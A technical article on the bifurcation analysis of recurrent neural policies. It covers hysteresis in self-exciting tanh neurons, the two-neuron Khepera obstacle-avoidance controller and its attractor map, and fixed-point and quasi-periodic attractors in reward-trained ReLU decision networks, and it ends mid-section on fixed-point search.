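# Bifurcation analysis of recurrent policy networks: multiple stable regimes in trained agents and what switches them

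## Recurrent policies as dynamical systems

A recurrent policy is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a robot, and carries an internal state from one moment to the next. Engineers use recurrent policies when the current observation is not enough to determine the right action. For example, an agent in a maze that sees only the neighbouring cells needs some record of where it has been. In dynamical-systems theory, bifurcation analysis is the study of how a system's long-run behaviour changes qualitatively when a parameter passes a critical value. Researchers can use it to study whether a trained agent can settle into several lasting patterns of behaviour under the same observation, and what switches it between them.

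In discrete time a recurrent policy has two parts, an update and a readout:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)),  a(t) = π(h(t)).

Here o(t) is the observation at step t, a(t) is the action, and the hidden state h(t) is the vector of internal activations the network passes to the next step. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same update, except that π also takes the observation as input and may draw the action at random. A feedforward network is the special case with no hidden state. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes it as a memoryless map, in which the same observation always produces the same output. In a recurrent network, the output also depends on the hidden state, so it can differ for the same observation.

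If the observation stays constant for a long time, the hidden state will usually settle into some pattern, such as a constant value or a repeating sequence. The agent has more than one regime if different histories lead to different settled patterns and π turns these patterns into different actions. Patterns can also differ without changing the actions. Pasemann (2017), in *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop*, describes a small robot that avoids obstacles with a hidden layer of eight neurons, only two of which drive the motors. Two of the other neurons end up in a two-step cycle after a complete right turn and a four-step cycle after a complete left turn, but this difference has no direct effect on the wheels. The controller could use it as a memory for later decisions, but unless it leads to different actions, the two patterns do not count as separate regimes.

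### Freezing the observation

During normal operation the observation changes at almost every step, so the network generally has no state at which it can come to rest. Analysts therefore usually hold the observation at one value ō and study h(t+1) = f(h(t), ō). This frozen-input system is autonomous, meaning its rule does not change with time, so the standard theory applies to it. They then shift ō slightly and repeat the analysis. This treats the observation as a parameter and the policy as a family of dynamical systems, one for each observation.

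Pasemann justifies treating the sensor signals as parameters on the grounds that they change slowly. This is a fair first approximation if the network can always converge before the signals have moved far, but analyzing inputs that change about as fast as the hidden state requires other tools. Over some ranges of the input, the settled patterns only shift and deform. Their number or type changes at the boundaries between these ranges, which are the bifurcation points.

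Some tasks make the assumption of slowness unnecessary, because their inputs are constant for long stretches by design. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on cognitive tasks with distinct phases, such as a memory phase and a response phase, and treated each phase as an autonomous system. To see how the resting states of one phase relate to those of the next, they interpolated between the two phases' inputs in steps of 0.05 and searched for resting states at every step. In a network trained on a single memory task, the ring of resting states that stored the remembered direction persisted throughout the sweep and only rotated. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, ran a similar sweep for the same task in a network trained on fifteen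 tasks at once. They found a single stable state at the response end and a ring of nearly neutral states near the memory end. The sweep therefore crossed a bifurcation in one network but not in the other, so the task alone does not determine how many stable states a network has.

Holding the observation fixed at each of a range of values requires three assumptions: the update rule is smooth, only a few dimensions of the hidden state matter near a bifurcation, and the rule does not change with time.

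### Fixed points, cycles and bifurcations

A fixed point is a state h* that the update maps to itself, h* = f(h*, ō). A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit that the system repeats, such as A, B, C, A, B, C. An attractor is a state or set of states to which nearby trajectories converge and where they then stay. The path to an attractor is the transient, and all the starting states that lead to the same attractor form its basin of attraction. At a given frozen input, a network is monostable if it has one attractor, bistable if it has two, and multistable if it has two or more.

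The stability of a fixed point depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of the update with respect to the hidden state. A small deviation δ from the fixed point obeys δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t). It dies out if all eigenvalues of J have magnitude below 1 and grows along some direction if any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1. The same test applies to a cycle of p steps if J is taken from the p-fold update, since every point of the cycle is a fixed point of that map. In a network of tanh neurons with weight matrix W, the Jacobian at a fixed point is W with row i multiplied by 1 − hᵢ², where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2018) describes this factor as a squashing action, because a neuron close to −1 or +1 passes on almost nothing of a small disturbance. The test is inconclusive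 when an eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1, which is where bifurcations of fixed points occur.

When a real eigenvalue reaches +1, the system typically undergoes a fold (saddle-node) bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and disappear or, in the opposite direction, appear together. At −1, it undergoes a period-doubling (flip) bifurcation. Deviations from the fixed point change sign at every step, the fixed point loses its stability, and in the standard case a stable two-step cycle takes over. When a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches magnitude 1, the system undergoes a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, and the state begins to circle the old fixed point. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) describes this as the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation, which produces oscillations in continuous time.

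The circling motion follows from the reduced equation that Hazelden and Shea-Brown list for the Neimark-Sacker case. Each step rotates the state by a fixed angle ω and changes its distance r from the fixed point to (1+μ)r − r³, where μ is the parameter. When μ is slightly below zero, r shrinks to zero, and when μ is slightly above zero, r settles at √μ, where growth and shrinkage cancel. If ω is not a rational fraction of a full turn, the state never returns exactly to an earlier position, and the resulting sustained oscillation is called a quasi-periodic attractor. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports such attractors in networks trained by reward, alongside pairs of stable fixed points that represent decisions. These attractors need suitable weights, however. For one class of discrete-time networks, *Chaos and Asymptotical Stability in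 Discrete-time Neural Networks* proves that symmetric connections rule out the Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, because all eigenvalues are then real.

### A neuron with two stable states

The smallest network that shows all of this at work, apart from the circling motion, is a single neuron that feeds its own output back to itself:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u).

The hidden state x is a number between −1 and +1, and u is the frozen observation. We can turn this neuron into an agent by having the readout steer left when x is negative and right when x is positive. Pasemann analyses the same neuron in terms of its activation before the tanh, and Ceni and colleagues analyse the equation with an arbitrary self-weight instead of 2.

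At u = 0 the fixed points are the solutions of x = tanh(2x), which are 0 and two values near −0.958 and +0.958. The Jacobian of a single neuron is the slope of its update, which equals 2(1 − x²) at a fixed point. The slope at 0 is 2, so a small deviation doubles at every step. At ±0.958 it is about 0.17, and a small deviation shrinks to roughly a sixth of its size at every step. The unstable point at 0 is the border between the two basins. A neuron that starts at 0.05 passes through 0.10, 0.20, 0.37, 0.63, 0.85 and 0.94 on its way to +0.958, and one that starts at −0.05 passes through the negatives of these values on its way to −0.958.

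A fold requires a fixed point where the slope is 1. Setting 2(1 − x²) = 1 gives x = ±0.707. Solving the fixed-point equation for the input gives u = artanh(x) − 2x, which is −0.881 + 1.414 = 0.533 at x = −0.707 and −0.533 at x = +0.707. The lower stable state therefore exists only while u is below 0.533, and the upper one only while u is above −0.533, so the neuron is bistable between these two values.

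| Frozen input u | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.995 | none | none |
| −0.5 | −0.986 | +0.585 | +0.802 |
| 0 | −0.958 | 0 | +0.958 |
| +0.5 | −0.802 | −0.585 | +0.986 |
| +1.0 | none | none | +0.995 |

As the input rises slowly from u = −1, the neuron follows the lower state, from −0.995 through −0.958 at u = 0 to −0.802 at u = 0.5, and the agent keeps steering left. The unstable state approaches from above, and its distance from the lower state falls from 0.958 at u = 0 to 0.217 at u = 0.5. At u = 0.533 the two states merge at −0.707 and vanish, and x climbs to +0.987. When the input is lowered again, the neuron stays on the upper state through u = 0, where x is now +0.958, and drops back only at u = −0.533. This is hysteresis. Between the two folds, the steering direction depends on whether the input came from above or below. Pasemann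 shows this loop for the same self-weight and calls the neuron a hysteresis element, a form of short-term memory.

The sweep needs to be slow because the neuron takes time to jump after u passes the fold. Just past the fold, at u = 0.54, the update barely moves x while it is near −0.707, and a neuron that starts at −0.958 needs roughly forty steps to reach the upper state. A faster sweep carries u well beyond 0.533 before the jump becomes visible. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) mention such delays in *Tipping points in open systems* as a well-documented effect of passing through a bifurcation. Because of these delays, the input at which a simulated agent changes its behaviour may not be the bifurcation point.

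The width of the bistable range depends on the self-weight m. According to the formula of Ceni and colleagues, the folds are at u = ±(m√((m−1)/m) − artanh√((m−1)/m)), which gives 0 for m = 1, ±0.533 for m = 2 and ±1.30 for m = 3. With a self-weight between 0 and 1, there is one fixed point for every input and no hysteresis. Below −1, period doubling can occur. With m = −2 and u = 0, the neuron alternates between +0.958 and −0.958, and the agent would steer alternately left and right.

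Ceni and colleagues count only the fold, the flip and the Neimark-Sacker bifurcation as those a fixed point undergoes when a single parameter varies, whereas Hazelden and Shea-Brown also list the pitchfork and the transcritical bifurcation. These two need special structure, as the formula shows for the pitchfork. If the constant input u is exactly 0 and the self-weight rises through 1, the fixed point at 0 splits symmetrically into three. With any other constant input, the symmetry is gone and the new pair of states appears through a fold.

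### How an input changes behaviour

An input can change what an agent does in three ways, which call for different evidence.

The mildest effect of a temporary input is a passing deviation. If the neuron sits at −0.958 and u rises from 0 to 0.3, the fixed point moves to −0.908 and the state follows. Both return once u is back at 0. If a network has a single attractor under its resting input, and that attractor's basin is the whole state space, the state returns to it after any temporary input, however strong, although the return may be long.

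An input can also move the state into another basin without changing the attractors at the resting input. At u = 0, anything that leaves x above 0 switches the neuron in this way, whether it is a brief pulse, noise or an experimenter's direct change to the hidden state. From then on, the agent steers right under the same observation that used to make it steer left. Showing that such a switch has happened requires knowing where the basin boundary lies and which side of it the state ends up on.

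Finally, the attractor can disappear. If u rises above 0.533 and stays there, the left-steering state no longer exists and the neuron switches without a further push. This switch depends on the level of the input, so a sweep of the frozen input reveals it. A pulse can involve both mechanisms. The lower state is absent while the pulse holds u above 0.533, but if the pulse ends before x has crossed 0, the lower state reappears and the neuron falls back to it.

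In climate science, Ashwin and colleagues distinguish tipping caused by a bifurcation, by noise, and by the rate of change. In the third kind, a system fails to keep up with an attractor that moves but never vanishes. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) describes rate-induced tipping as the crossing of a threshold such as a basin boundary, so in the terms used here the system enters another basin, partly because the boundary itself moves. The example neuron cannot tip this way. As long as u stays between −0.533 and 0.533, a state at or below −0.707 can rise at most to tanh(−1.414 + 0.533) = −0.707, so no sequence of inputs in the bistable range can push it above that value, however abruptly the inputs change. This is not guaranteed for networks with more neurons, so a slow sweep that finds no fold does not prove that fast changes cannot cause tipping.

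### What the method takes for granted

The condition 2(1 − x²) = 1 works because tanh is smooth. If tanh is replaced with a straight line that cuts off at −1 and +1, then for inputs between −1 and +1 the neuron has stable states at −1 and +1, where the slope is 0, and an unstable one at x = −u, where the slope is 2. As u rises to 1, the unstable state meets the lower stable one and both disappear. The hysteresis loop looks much as before, but no slope ever equals 1, so a search for an eigenvalue of 1 would miss the event. *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* (2019) studies such events, called border-collision bifurcations, and applies them to recurrent networks. They matter for networks with rectified linear (ReLU) units, whose response consists of straight pieces that can be analyzed one at a time. For a map with two pieces, *Bifurcations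 and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) computes the fixed point of each piece and accepts it only if it lies on that piece's side of the border.

The method is feasible for networks with hundreds of neurons because it assumes that only a few dimensions matter. Near a bifurcation, deviations in most directions die out quickly, leaving slow motion along one or two critical directions. Centre-manifold theory makes this precise. Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested a consequence of the theory in tanh networks of 32 neurons. As the networks approached each bifurcation, the effect of small weight changes on their trajectories concentrated in one direction, or in two for the Neimark-Sacker bifurcation.

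All this holds only locally. Take two of the example neurons with u = 0 and no connection between them. Each can be up or down, which makes four attractors. Now let the second neuron feed the first with weight γ. The eigenvalues at the origin are still 2 and 2, so a linear analysis there shows no change. But the second neuron, resting at ±0.958, gives the first an input of ±0.958γ, which lies beyond the fold at 0.533 once γ exceeds 0.556. The first neuron then has to take the same state as the second, and two of the four attractors disappear. Ceni and colleagues use the general form of this example to show that local analysis at the origin does not reveal the number of attractors. They also observed that trained networks use additional dimensions when they switch between stable states. A plot of the two or three directions with the most variance, the common way to look at hidden states, can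 therefore miss the path between those states.

The rule must not change with time, so the weights must stay fixed as well as the observation. This excludes an agent that keeps learning while it acts. When the observation changes, the attractors found by holding it at its current value, which Ashwin and colleagues call quasi-static, indicate only where the state is heading at that moment. Hazelden and Shea-Brown list input-driven transitions among the cases that may violate the conditions of their theory.

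### Open loop and closed loop

The analysis so far treats the network in open loop, with an experimenter setting the inputs. In closed loop, the agent's actions change the environment, which supplies the next observation, so the object of study is the joint state of network and environment. A network that is stable alone can form an unstable system with its environment. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) shows this for a linear network that has to push a mass to a target while observing only the mass's position. Early in training, the recurrent weights are close to zero, so the network alone is highly stable. But the coupled system then has eigenvalues 1 ± √σ, where σ measures the overlap between the network's input and output weights, and at least one of them has magnitude above 1 whenever σ is nonzero. If σ is negative, the mass swings around the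 target in growing oscillations. One could not predict these oscillations from the network alone. Li and colleagues accordingly define their attractors on the combined state of agent and environment, and include the resets at the end of each episode as sudden jumps. Closing the loop can also change the number of regimes. If steering left gradually raises u in the example neuron and steering right gradually lowers it, each stable state leads the agent to the observation at which that state vanishes. The two open-loop attractors then become a single closed-loop cycle in which the agent alternates between turning left and turning right.

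## A two-neuron robot controller with overlapping stable states

Two neurons like the one in the example above, each inhibiting the other, are enough to steer a robot out of a dead end. Hülse and Pasemann (2002) analyzed such a network in *Dynamical neural Schmitt trigger for robot control*. A Schmitt trigger is an electronic switch with hysteresis. Because the network has only two neurons and two inputs, they could map its attractors over the whole range of inputs.

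### The task and the evolved network

*Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control* (Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi, 2003) describes a controller for the Khepera, a miniature two-wheeled robot with infrared proximity sensors around its body. The controller has two inputs, the mean of the three left front sensors and the mean of the three right front sensors. Both lie between −1 and +1 and rise as an obstacle gets closer. Two tanh neurons drive the wheels, with positive outputs for forward and negative outputs for backward. There are no other neurons, so the two outputs make up the entire hidden state.

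An evolutionary algorithm produced the network in a simulator by adding and deleting connections at random, changing their weights, and keeping the variants that scored well. The score adds up two terms over a trial:

F = Σₜ [κ₁(O₁ + O₂) + κ₂|O₁ − O₂|].

O₁ and O₂ are the outputs to the two wheels, and κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. The first term rewards driving forward, and the second, with a negative κ₂, penalizes curves. A collision ends the trial. The score has no term for corners or memory, but a robot that stalls in a corner stops earning points, so selection favours controllers that get out.

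Pasemann and colleagues report that the successful networks all had the same wiring, which they call the minimal recurrent controller. In the network that Hülse and Pasemann analyzed, one neuron has a self-connection of 3.19 and receives inhibition of weight −7.42 from the other. The second has a self-connection of 1.46 and receives inhibition of weight −2.94 from the first. The physical robot avoided obstacles and explored about as well as the simulated one, and it could get out of sharp corners and dead ends.

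### How wide each neuron's hysteresis is

Taken alone, each neuron is the self-exciting neuron of the previous section with a different self-weight w. Its folds lie symmetrically around zero, so doubling the fold position given there yields the width of its hysteresis interval:

Δu = 2[√(w(w − 1)) − artanh√(1 − 1/w)].

Hülse and Pasemann use this width to characterize the two neurons. The first neuron has a self-connection of w = 3.19, which gives a width of about 2.92, with folds near ±1.46. The second has w = 1.46, which gives a width of about 0.37, with folds near ±0.18. The first neuron therefore has a much stronger memory than the second, although its self-connection is only about twice as large.

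Here u is the neuron's total input, which includes the weighted sensor reading and the inhibition from the other wheel neuron. A large input weight makes the hysteresis interval narrow in sensor units. The inhibition is much larger than either fold value. When one wheel neuron changes sign, it shifts the other's input by almost twice the inhibitory weight, which can move that neuron across its whole hysteresis interval.

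### The map of the two inputs

Hülse and Pasemann's map of the input plane has regions with one, two and three fixed-point attractors, and another where two fixed points coexist with a period-2 orbit (a two-step cycle). How the fixed-point regions arise is easiest to see in a symmetric version that Pasemann and colleagues built by hand, with self-connections of 2, mutual inhibition of −3.5 and input weights of −7. Each neuron has the same self-connection as the example neuron, so its folds are also at ±0.533.

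To steer away from obstacles, each sensor input has to inhibit the wheel on the opposite side. With L and R for the left and right inputs, the right wheel neuron then receives −7L plus −3.5 times the left wheel's output. If the left wheel runs forward at nearly full speed, the total is −7L − 3.5. The right wheel can keep running forward while this is above −0.533, so while L is below −0.42. If the left wheel runs backward, the total is −7L + 3.5, and the limit moves to 0.58. The same calculation for every combination of signs gives four possible fixed points:

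| Left wheel, right wheel | Motion | Stable while |
|---|---|---|
| forward, forward | straight ahead | L and R both below −0.42 |
| forward, backward | right turn | L above −0.58 and R below 0.58 |
| backward, forward | left turn | R above −0.58 and L below 0.58 |
| backward, backward | reverse | L and R both above 0.42 |

The limits shift slightly where both inputs are close to them. In open space, with both inputs near −1, driving straight ahead is the only attractor. With an obstacle only on the left, so that L is 0 and R is −1, turning right is the only attractor. When both inputs are near 0, both turns are stable. When L and R both lie between −0.58 and −0.42, there are three attractors: turning left, turning right and driving straight ahead. There are also three when both inputs lie between 0.42 and 0.58, but reversing replaces driving straight ahead.

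The basins are also simple when the two inputs are equal. The difference between the neurons' total inputs is then 5.5 times the difference between their outputs, so whichever output is larger stays larger at every step. At L = R = 0, the robot ends up turning right if the left wheel's output starts out larger and left if the right wheel's output does. During an established turn, the outputs are almost at +1 and −1. Switching the turn by changing the hidden state directly means reversing their order, which takes a disturbance about as large as the whole range of the outputs.

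### An orbit that should not appear in use

The period-2 orbit arises because mutual inhibition can make both neurons change sign together. When both outputs are positive, each neuron pushes the other down, and once both are negative, each pushes the other back up. The alternation continues only if inhibition outweighs self-excitation in both neurons, as it does in the evolved network (7.42 against 3.19 in one neuron and 2.94 against 1.46 in the other). With no net input from the sensors, the outputs alternate between about (1.00, 0.92) and (−1.00, −0.92). The eigenvalues at these points have magnitudes below 0.3, so the orbit is an attractor.

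Such an orbit is normal for this wiring. *Behavior control in the sensorimotor loop with short-term synaptic dynamics* (Toutounji and Pasemann, 2014) cites an earlier result that a ring of sigmoid neurons can be bistable only if it has an even number of inhibitory connections, and that periodic attractors then coexist with the two fixed points.

Hülse and Pasemann nevertheless expect nobody to observe the orbit on a working robot. The order in which the attractors disappear supports this expectation. A robot in open space drives straight ahead with both outputs positive. As it approaches an obstacle, this state vanishes well before the inputs reach the central region that contains the orbit. One neuron's output turns negative first, which relieves the other neuron of inhibition and keeps its output positive. By the time the inputs reach the centre, the network is in one of the two turning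 states. To enter the orbit, both inputs would have to jump into the central region almost at once while the outputs were still nearly equal. If that happened and the inputs stayed there, the wheels would receive alternating commands that average to about zero, and the robot would stand still.

In the symmetric version, the orbit at L = R = 0 exists but is not an attractor, because any difference between the two outputs grows by about 45% per step. Starting from 1.0 and 0.9, the outputs change sign a few times and the network settles into a turn within six steps. So the evolved and hand-built weights produce the same useful behaviour with different sets of attractors.

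### Leaving corners and dead ends

A purely reactive robot can get stuck in a corner. It turns away from the left wall until the right wall is closer, turns back, and repeats this indefinitely. The minimal recurrent controller avoids this because, over an interval of sensor input, it keeps the robot turning in the direction it started. In the evolved network, this hysteresis interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6 for input 1, more than half of the sensor range. The symmetric version has nearly the same interval. With R held at 0, a right turn continues until L falls below −0.58, and a left turn continues until L rises above 0.58.

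The self-connections add two narrower hysteresis intervals, which matter when an obstacle is on one side only. In the symmetric version, the robot begins a right turn when L rises above −0.42 but stops only when L falls below −0.58, so it turns somewhat further than it would if it stopped at −0.42. Pasemann and colleagues attribute the turning angle at ordinary obstacles to the narrow intervals, and the escape from sharp corners and deadlocks to the broad one.

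This memory lasts only while the obstacles are in range. Once both readings drop towards −1, the turning states vanish and the robot drives straight again, whatever it did before. The controller is multistable near obstacles and monostable in open space, so a brief disturbance cannot leave it turning permanently.

### What each connection contributes

Pasemann and colleagues also ran lesion experiments, disabling parts of a controller to identify which ones a behaviour depends on. For the symmetric version, one can use the equations to work out how each deletion affects the stable states and so predict the robot's behaviour.

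Without the self-connections, a wheel changes direction at the same reading, −0.5, whether the obstacle is approaching or receding, so the robot loses its extra turning angle. The broad interval shrinks from ±0.58 to ±0.39, so the robot should still get out of many corners, though less reliably. The period-2 orbit also becomes an attractor, because small differences between the two neurons no longer grow near it. If just one self-connection is missing, the robot loses the extra turning angle on one side only.

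Deleting one of the two inhibitory connections does more damage. If the left wheel neuron no longer inhibits the right one, the turn direction in a corner with moderate readings on both sides depends on L alone and flips within ±0.08 instead of ±0.58. A small movement is enough to reverse the turn, so the robot is likely to dither between the walls. Without either inhibitory connection, the wheels are independent. Both run backward when both readings exceed 0.08 and forward again when both fall below −0.08, so a robot facing a corner head-on would shuttle back and forth.

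These deletions show what the connections do in this network, but a controller can escape from dead ends without hysteresis. In *The Role of Non-linearity for Evolved Multifunctional Robot Behavior*, Hülse, Wischmann and Pasemann evolved Khepera controllers that also had to find a light and stop in front of it. One run began with a recurrent obstacle-avoidance network and let evolution change any part of it. Evolution removed every recurrent connection, and the resulting feedforward controller still escaped from dead ends. Hysteresis is one solution to the task, and evolution found it repeatedly when controllers had only two averaged proximity inputs. Observing an escape is therefore not enough to infer that a controller is bistable.

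### Why a complete map was possible

With two neurons and two inputs, covering the whole space at 100 values of each input and 10 starting values of each output takes a million short runs. At the same resolution, the eight-neuron, five-sensor controller from the previous section would take 10¹⁸. Even small networks can have complicated dynamics, however. Pasemann (2001), in *Complex dynamics and the structure of small neural networks*, reports periodic, quasi-periodic and chaotic attractors in networks of two and three neurons, many of them coexisting at the same parameters. The minimal recurrent controller is easy to map partly because its outputs are nearly always close to −1 or +1, and partly because its tanh units are smooth, so the fold formula gives the borders between regions directly.

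The map also assumes, as is usual, that sensor readings change slowly. *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop* (Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues, 2007) shows how this assumption fails in a single hysteresis neuron used to process sound. The neuron has a self-connection of 2.45, which puts its folds at inputs of ±0.87. A sound signal between −1 and +1, shifted down by a constant bias of 0.1, crosses the upper fold by only about 0.03, and the neuron moves slowly near a fold. At a sampling rate of 48 kHz, tones above roughly 300 Hz reverse before the neuron has completed the jump, so its output stays low. A frozen-input analysis would predict a switch in every cycle at any frequency. The Khepera's sensor readings change with the robot's movement, which is usually slow compared with the few steps the controller needs to switch.

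### Later controllers from the same group

The group went on to build other controllers around hysteresis and switchable oscillation. To make the Khepera seek light, Pasemann and colleagues kept the minimal recurrent controller fixed and let evolution add neurons and connections. After around 300 generations, one solution had a single extra neuron with strong negative self-feedback. This neuron and one of the motor neurons form a loop, which can oscillate or behave chaotically. The robot finds the light and stays near it by rocking forward and backward. Pasemann and colleagues explain that the fixed part drives the wheels at almost full speed, so the robot could otherwise stop only if its inputs balanced exactly, which sensor noise prevents.

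Hülse and colleagues describe a light-seeking controller that uses oscillation more deliberately. Its neurons output values between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning zero speed. In front of a light, both motor neurons begin to alternate between 0 and 1 at every step, and the robot stops because its inertia averages the commands. When an obstacle appears on the left, only one motor neuron oscillates and the robot turns right. Here the sensor reading switches a period-2 attractor on and off, whereas in the minimal recurrent controller it selects among fixed points. The same work includes a walking leg with a hysteresis neuron whose output swings between two values near −1 and +1. Feedback runs from the motors through the leg's movement to a joint sensor and back, so the leg alternates between two states that would each be stable under constant input.

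Grinke, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic plasticity in a recurrent neural network for versatile and adaptive behaviors*, transferred the two-neuron design to a six-legged walking robot. They set the self-connections to 2.4 and the mutual inhibition to −3.5 by hand. With these fixed weights, the robot escaped from a simple dead end but became trapped when there was a small gap between the obstacles. It turned away from one object, but the other triggered a turn back before the robot had turned far enough. Stronger self-connections would widen the hysteresis and prolong each turn, but if they are too strong, the robot can keep turning permanently or be unable to start a turn.

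Grinke and colleagues therefore let the weights change while the robot moved. Close obstacles strengthened the self-connections and the mutual inhibition, and the weights decayed again once the way was clear. In simulation, the robot successfully explored 49 of 50 random environments and failed in one with a very small confined space. During a difficult escape, the stronger weights removed the non-turning state, so the robot kept turning for much longer. Toutounji and Pasemann obtained a similar effect on a wheeled robot with neurons that adjust their own connection strengths as fast as the sensor readings change. The frozen-input map of a fixed two-neuron network no longer describes either robot, because the weights now also hold memory. The state would have to include them, which raises the number of dimensions from two to six in Toutounji and Pasemann's controller.

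## Decision networks: searching for fixed points and cycles

A network of 250 neurons has too many hidden states to map its attractors as Hülse and Pasemann did for two neurons. Researchers instead run such a network from a limited number of states to see where it settles, or solve numerically for states that the update leaves unchanged. Both methods can miss attractors. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one, raise a further difficulty because their attractors can vanish without the change in eigenvalues that usually comes first.

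### The same task learned from rewards and from labels

In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the same task in two ways and compared the resulting attractors. The task comes from experiments with animals, usually monkeys. *Dynamics of recurrent neural networks with piecewise linear activation function* (Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin, 2025) explains that the animal watches coloured moving dots, and a cue indicates whether it should report the dominant colour or the dominant direction of motion.

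In the network version, inputs A1 and A2 give the shares of dots in each colour, and B1 and B2 give the shares moving in each direction. Two more inputs carry the cue, and a seventh, the fixation signal, marks when the network must withhold its answer. If the cue selects colour, the correct answer depends on the sign of the coherence, A1 − A2, and the network has to ignore B1 and B2. A trial has a fixation stage, a stimulus stage, a delay without the stimulus, and a decision stage in which the network answers. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each stage, so the frozen-input analysis fits the task well.

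Each network had 250 ReLU units. One group learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they earn more reward than expected. Another group learned from labels giving the correct response at every step. Training stopped once a network reached 95% accuracy, so the two groups performed about equally well. Kononov and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on a simpler version of the task without the cue. They set the initial recurrent and input weights to random numbers between −δ and δ, and varied δ.

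To find the attractors, they held each stimulus on well beyond its normal duration and examined the activity that remained. Networks trained by reward settled into quasi-periodic attractors significantly more often than networks trained from labels, which almost always settled at fixed points. This difference held for both tasks and every δ they compared, although they show the proportions only as plots. In the reward-trained networks, quasi-periodic attractors were most common when the coherence was near zero, so the evidence was ambiguous. A larger δ made these attractors much more common in the reward-trained networks but had a negligible effect in the label-trained ones.

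Kononov and colleagues conclude that reward-based exploration leads to richer dynamics, and they propose that the oscillations help the network integrate ambiguous evidence. However, they compared only one algorithm of each kind and did not test whether suppressing the oscillations reduced accuracy. The effect of δ also suggests that the oscillations could come from the initial weights. For 250 units, the largest eigenvalues of such a random weight matrix exceed 1 in magnitude once δ is above about 0.11, so a wide initial distribution can produce oscillations that training from labels then removes and training by reward leaves in place. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin observed eigenvalues above 1 appearing during reward training.

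The reward-trained networks store the decision differently from the stimulus, using two stable fixed points to represent the two answers. Early in training, the network has a single undifferentiated attractor region and its accuracy stays at chance, 0.5. Accuracy rises as the network becomes bistable, which is plausible because the network has to hold its answer through a delay when the stimulus is absent. Two groups of neurons emerge at the same time as bistability, one active for positive coherence and the other for negative, with excitation within each group and inhibition between them. Networks trained from labels can also become bistable, but their two groups are usually unequal in size.

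### The mechanism in two neurons

Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin studied 89 reward-trained networks of the same size. In their example network, the delay stage has three attractors, one for each possible response, including continued fixation. When the stimulus ends, the state approaches the attractor whose basin it is in. The inputs during the delay are identical to those during fixation, so only the hidden state carries the choice. One of the three attractors is quasi-periodic but still corresponds to a definite response.

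They also built a two-neuron network by hand for the task without the cue. As in the minimal recurrent controller, each neuron excites itself and inhibits the other. The self-excitation weights are 0.775 and 0.520, and the inhibition weights are −0.411 and −0.448. During the delay, the neurons receive constant inputs of 0.860 and 1.375.

Because a ReLU neuron is either silent or linear, one can find every fixed point of this network by assuming which neurons are active, solving the resulting linear equations, and checking the solution against the assumption. Two neurons allow four assumptions:

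| Assumed active | Solution (h₁, h₂) | Agrees with the assumption? | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (2.00, 1.00) | yes | 1.09 and 0.20 |
| first only | (3.83, 0) | yes | 0.78 |
| second only | (0, 2.86) | yes | 0.52 |
| neither | (0, 0) | no, both inputs are positive | – |

The network therefore has two stable states and a saddle between them. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. The states that this saddle attracts form a line that separates the two basins.

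The stimulus temporarily changes the attractors. With A1 at full strength, the only attractor is (0, 0), and with A2 at full strength, it is (1.74, 0). The border crosses the h₁ axis between these two points, at 1.29. When the stimulus ends, the state therefore moves to (0, 2.86) after A1 and to (3.83, 0) after A2, and stays there throughout the delay.

### What a long simulation can miss

Running the two-neuron network from a few states at the delay input reveals the two stable states but not the saddle. Sussillo and Barak (2012) point out in *Opening the Black Box* that running a system forward leads to its attractors and running it backward leads to fixed points that repel in every direction, but neither leads to saddles. The saddle matters because it and its border determine how large a disturbance must be to switch the network.

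A simulation also finds at most one attractor per starting state. If a second attractor has a basin that covers 1% of the states from which the runs start, 100 random starts have a 37% chance of missing it. Most studies start from rest or from the end of the previous trial stage, which narrows the search further. When Kononov and colleagues find a quasi-periodic attractor for some stimulus, the network could also have a stable fixed point for the same stimulus that it reaches only from other starting states.

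Slow drift can also be mistaken for a fixed point. At u = 0.54, just past its fold, the state of the example neuron from the first section changes by as little as 0.0036 per step, so it would appear to have settled in a plot of a short run.

Fixed points of ReLU networks can be computed exactly. Kononov, Maslennikov and Nekorkin take the neurons that are active at a given moment of the simulation, delete the others, and solve for the fixed point of the remaining linear system. If all the fixed point's coordinates are positive and all the system's eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, they conclude that the run has reached a stable fixed point. The deleted neurons must also stay silent at that point, a condition they state in their theory.

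The eigenvalue test is weaker evidence for quasi-periodic attractors. Both papers classify an attractor as quasi-periodic if the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair with magnitude above 1. Such eigenvalues show that the state spirals away from the fixed point, and the simulation shows that the motion stays bounded because neurons fall silent as it grows. A long cycle or a chaotic attractor could also meet both conditions. The distinction matters little for whether the activity comes to rest, but the share of strictly quasi-periodic attractors could be lower than the papers report.

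### Searching for states that do not move

The standard search turns the problem into a minimisation. For a frozen observation ō, define

q(h) = ½‖f(h, ō) − h‖².

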